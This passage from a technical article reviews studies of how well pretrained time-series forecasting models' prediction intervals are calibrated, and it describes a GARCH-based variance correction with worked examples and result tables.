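Coverage also fell at longer horizons. In a longer version of the simulation, TimesFM-3's coverage dropped from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over steps 25 to 48, and AutoARIMA's dropped from 76.0% to 72.0%.

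### Two calibration studies on real data

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five pretrained models on six datasets, including blood glucose, crime reports and retail sales. They measured calibration error as the average absolute gap, over nine quantile levels, between the level and the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile. The pretrained models generally had an error near or below 0.05, except on patent data, where every method did badly. They were usually better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset.

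An error of 0.05 at each limit can lower an 80% interval's coverage to 70%. This happens if 15% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 15% fall above the 90% quantile. The measure can also detect errors that interval coverage misses. If no outcomes fall below the interval and 20% fall above it, its coverage is the correct 80%, but both limits are wrong by 0.10.

Adler and colleagues also compared actual with nominal coverage at the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% levels, keeping the sign of the difference. ARIMA's intervals covered too much on most datasets, whereas AutoARIMA's covered too little on most of the simulated processes. Heavy tails could explain ARIMA's excess coverage. With the Student t shock of the calculated case, Gaussian intervals cover 5.7 percentage points too much on average at these four levels, but too little at 99%. ARIMA's intervals could therefore be too wide at the tested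 levels and still too narrow at levels such as 99%.

Another of their experiments fits the same explanation. They kept each pretrained network but retrained its output layer to produce a Gaussian distribution, a Student t, a mixture of distributions, or quantiles. The Gaussian intervals were consistently too wide at these levels. The other three versions had smaller errors, similar to one another.

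Some networks make long forecasts in stages. They forecast a limited number of steps, treat those forecasts as observed data, and continue from there. In the first section's autoregression, this would give a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.28 two steps ahead, and an 80% interval would cover 68%. Adler and colleagues found that all the models that worked in stages gave intervals that were too narrow at long horizons. Feeding back many random paths gave better calibration than feeding back one path for each quantile, and forecasting more steps at once also helped.

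The 2026 calibration study covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. Its first measure, like that of Adler and colleagues, pools all the steps ahead. It adds two stricter measures. One calculates the error at each step ahead separately and then averages the results. The other also compares dates on which the predicted quantile was high with dates on which it was low.

| Average calibration error | All steps pooled | Each step separately | Also by predicted value |
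|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt (larger version) | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The error cannot shrink from left to right, because positive and negative gaps cancel less. For example, if 5% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile one step ahead and 15% do so two steps ahead, the pooled error is zero but the separate errors average 0.05.

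The stricter measures also use smaller groups, so chance adds more to them. Correcting for this shrinks the rise in the last column for TimesFM-2.5 from 0.024 to 0.006. But some errors are large. When one model predicted high air pollution in hourly data, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. The average doesn't show this because the errors at low predicted values went in the other direction.

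Adler and colleagues described the models as "well-calibrated" in 2025, while the 2026 study found widespread miscalibration, although the better models had similar pooled errors in both. Adler and colleagues compared the models mainly with ARIMA and N-BEATS, whereas the 2026 study compared them with perfect calibration and broke down the pooled average.

A forecaster can correct some of the error without retraining the network. If 16% of past outcomes fell below the 10% quantile, the forecaster can use a lower quantile instead. In the 2026 study, relabelling quantiles this way, with the correction fitted on the earliest 20% of the forecasts, reduced the pooled error by 37% on average but reduced the error at separate steps by only 19%. A single correction for all steps moves them all in the same direction, so it cannot fix both the 5% and the 15% in the example.

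### Adding a variance equation to a learned forecast

Intervals that cover too many outcomes in some periods and too few in others need a correction that changes over time. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* gives an example with daily bicycle rentals in Washington. The 80% intervals of three pretrained models had nearly correct average coverage, but over some stretches of 100 forecasts they covered less than 60% of outcomes. The forecast errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks.

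The proposed remedy fits a GARCH-type model to the pretrained model's forecast errors:

1. Summarize the predicted quantiles by one standard deviation, σ̂(t), the value for which Gaussian quantiles around the point forecast fit them best.
2. Divide each of the last 256 forecast errors by the σ̂ stated for that date.
3. Fit several GARCH-type models to these normalized errors, with Gaussian or skewed t shocks. Keep the one with the most accurate coverage on the latest 20% of them, and refit it to all 256.
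4. Use it to forecast a correction factor s(t), and multiply σ̂(t) by it.
5. Take the multipliers from the fitted shock distribution.

With f(t) for the learned point forecast, the model for the outcome is

y(t) = f(t) + σ̂(t)s(t)z(t).

This is the general formula from the first section, with σ(t) split into a learned part and a GARCH part. The forecaster again depends on a variance equation and an estimated shock distribution.

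The GARCH part also corrects a constant error in σ̂(t). If the predicted quantiles are those of a Student t with 5 degrees of freedom and variance 1, step 1 gives σ̂(t) = 0.87 instead of 1. The normalized errors then have a variance of about 1.32, and s(t) corrects for the excess over 1.

Suppose σ̂ is 10, s is 1 and the last normalized error was 3. With GARCH coefficients of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the next s² is 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 1.80, so the half-width of a Gaussian 80% interval rises from 12.8 to 17.2. Quantile tracking, a close relative of adaptive conformal inference, adds the same amount to the half-width after every miss, whatever its size. With the step size used in the paper's comparison, that amount would be about 0.3 here.

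The tests used four daily series and three pretrained models. The main measure is how far coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts typically differs from 80%. Chance alone would make this difference about 4 percentage points, even for a correct interval with independent misses. These results are for TimesFM, one to four days ahead, with median widths relative to its own intervals.

| Series | TimesFM's own intervals | Adaptive conformal | Quantile tracking | Volatility-corrected | Width, adaptive conformal | Width, volatility-corrected |
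|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 7.3 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Colorado River flow | 9.4 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 6.2 | 1.38 | 0.87 |
| New York electricity demand | 10.3 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 4.8 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 8.9 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 1.14 | 1.08 |

The corrected intervals come close to the 4 points that chance would produce. Average coverage does not show the difference, because it was between 77% and 82% for both the adaptive and the corrected intervals on all four series. Changing the step size of the adaptive methods did not eliminate the difference.

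Nine to sixteen days ahead, the correction still raised TimesFM's average coverage for electricity demand from 66% to 80%. For bicycle rentals and nitrogen dioxide, the corrected intervals had hardly better rolling coverage than TimesFM's own. One reason is that GARCH forecasts return to the long-run variance as the horizon grows.

The comparison also leaves out an ordinary ARMA-GARCH model fitted directly to each series, so it shows that a variance equation improves a pretrained model's intervals, but not that the pretrained model is needed.

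At higher nominal levels, the corrected intervals depend more on the fitted shock distribution. In Chronos's forecasts for the Colorado River nine to sixteen days ahead, the corrected 90% intervals from this pretrained model covered only 84% of outcomes. Adaptive conformal intervals covered 89% but were nearly three times as wide.
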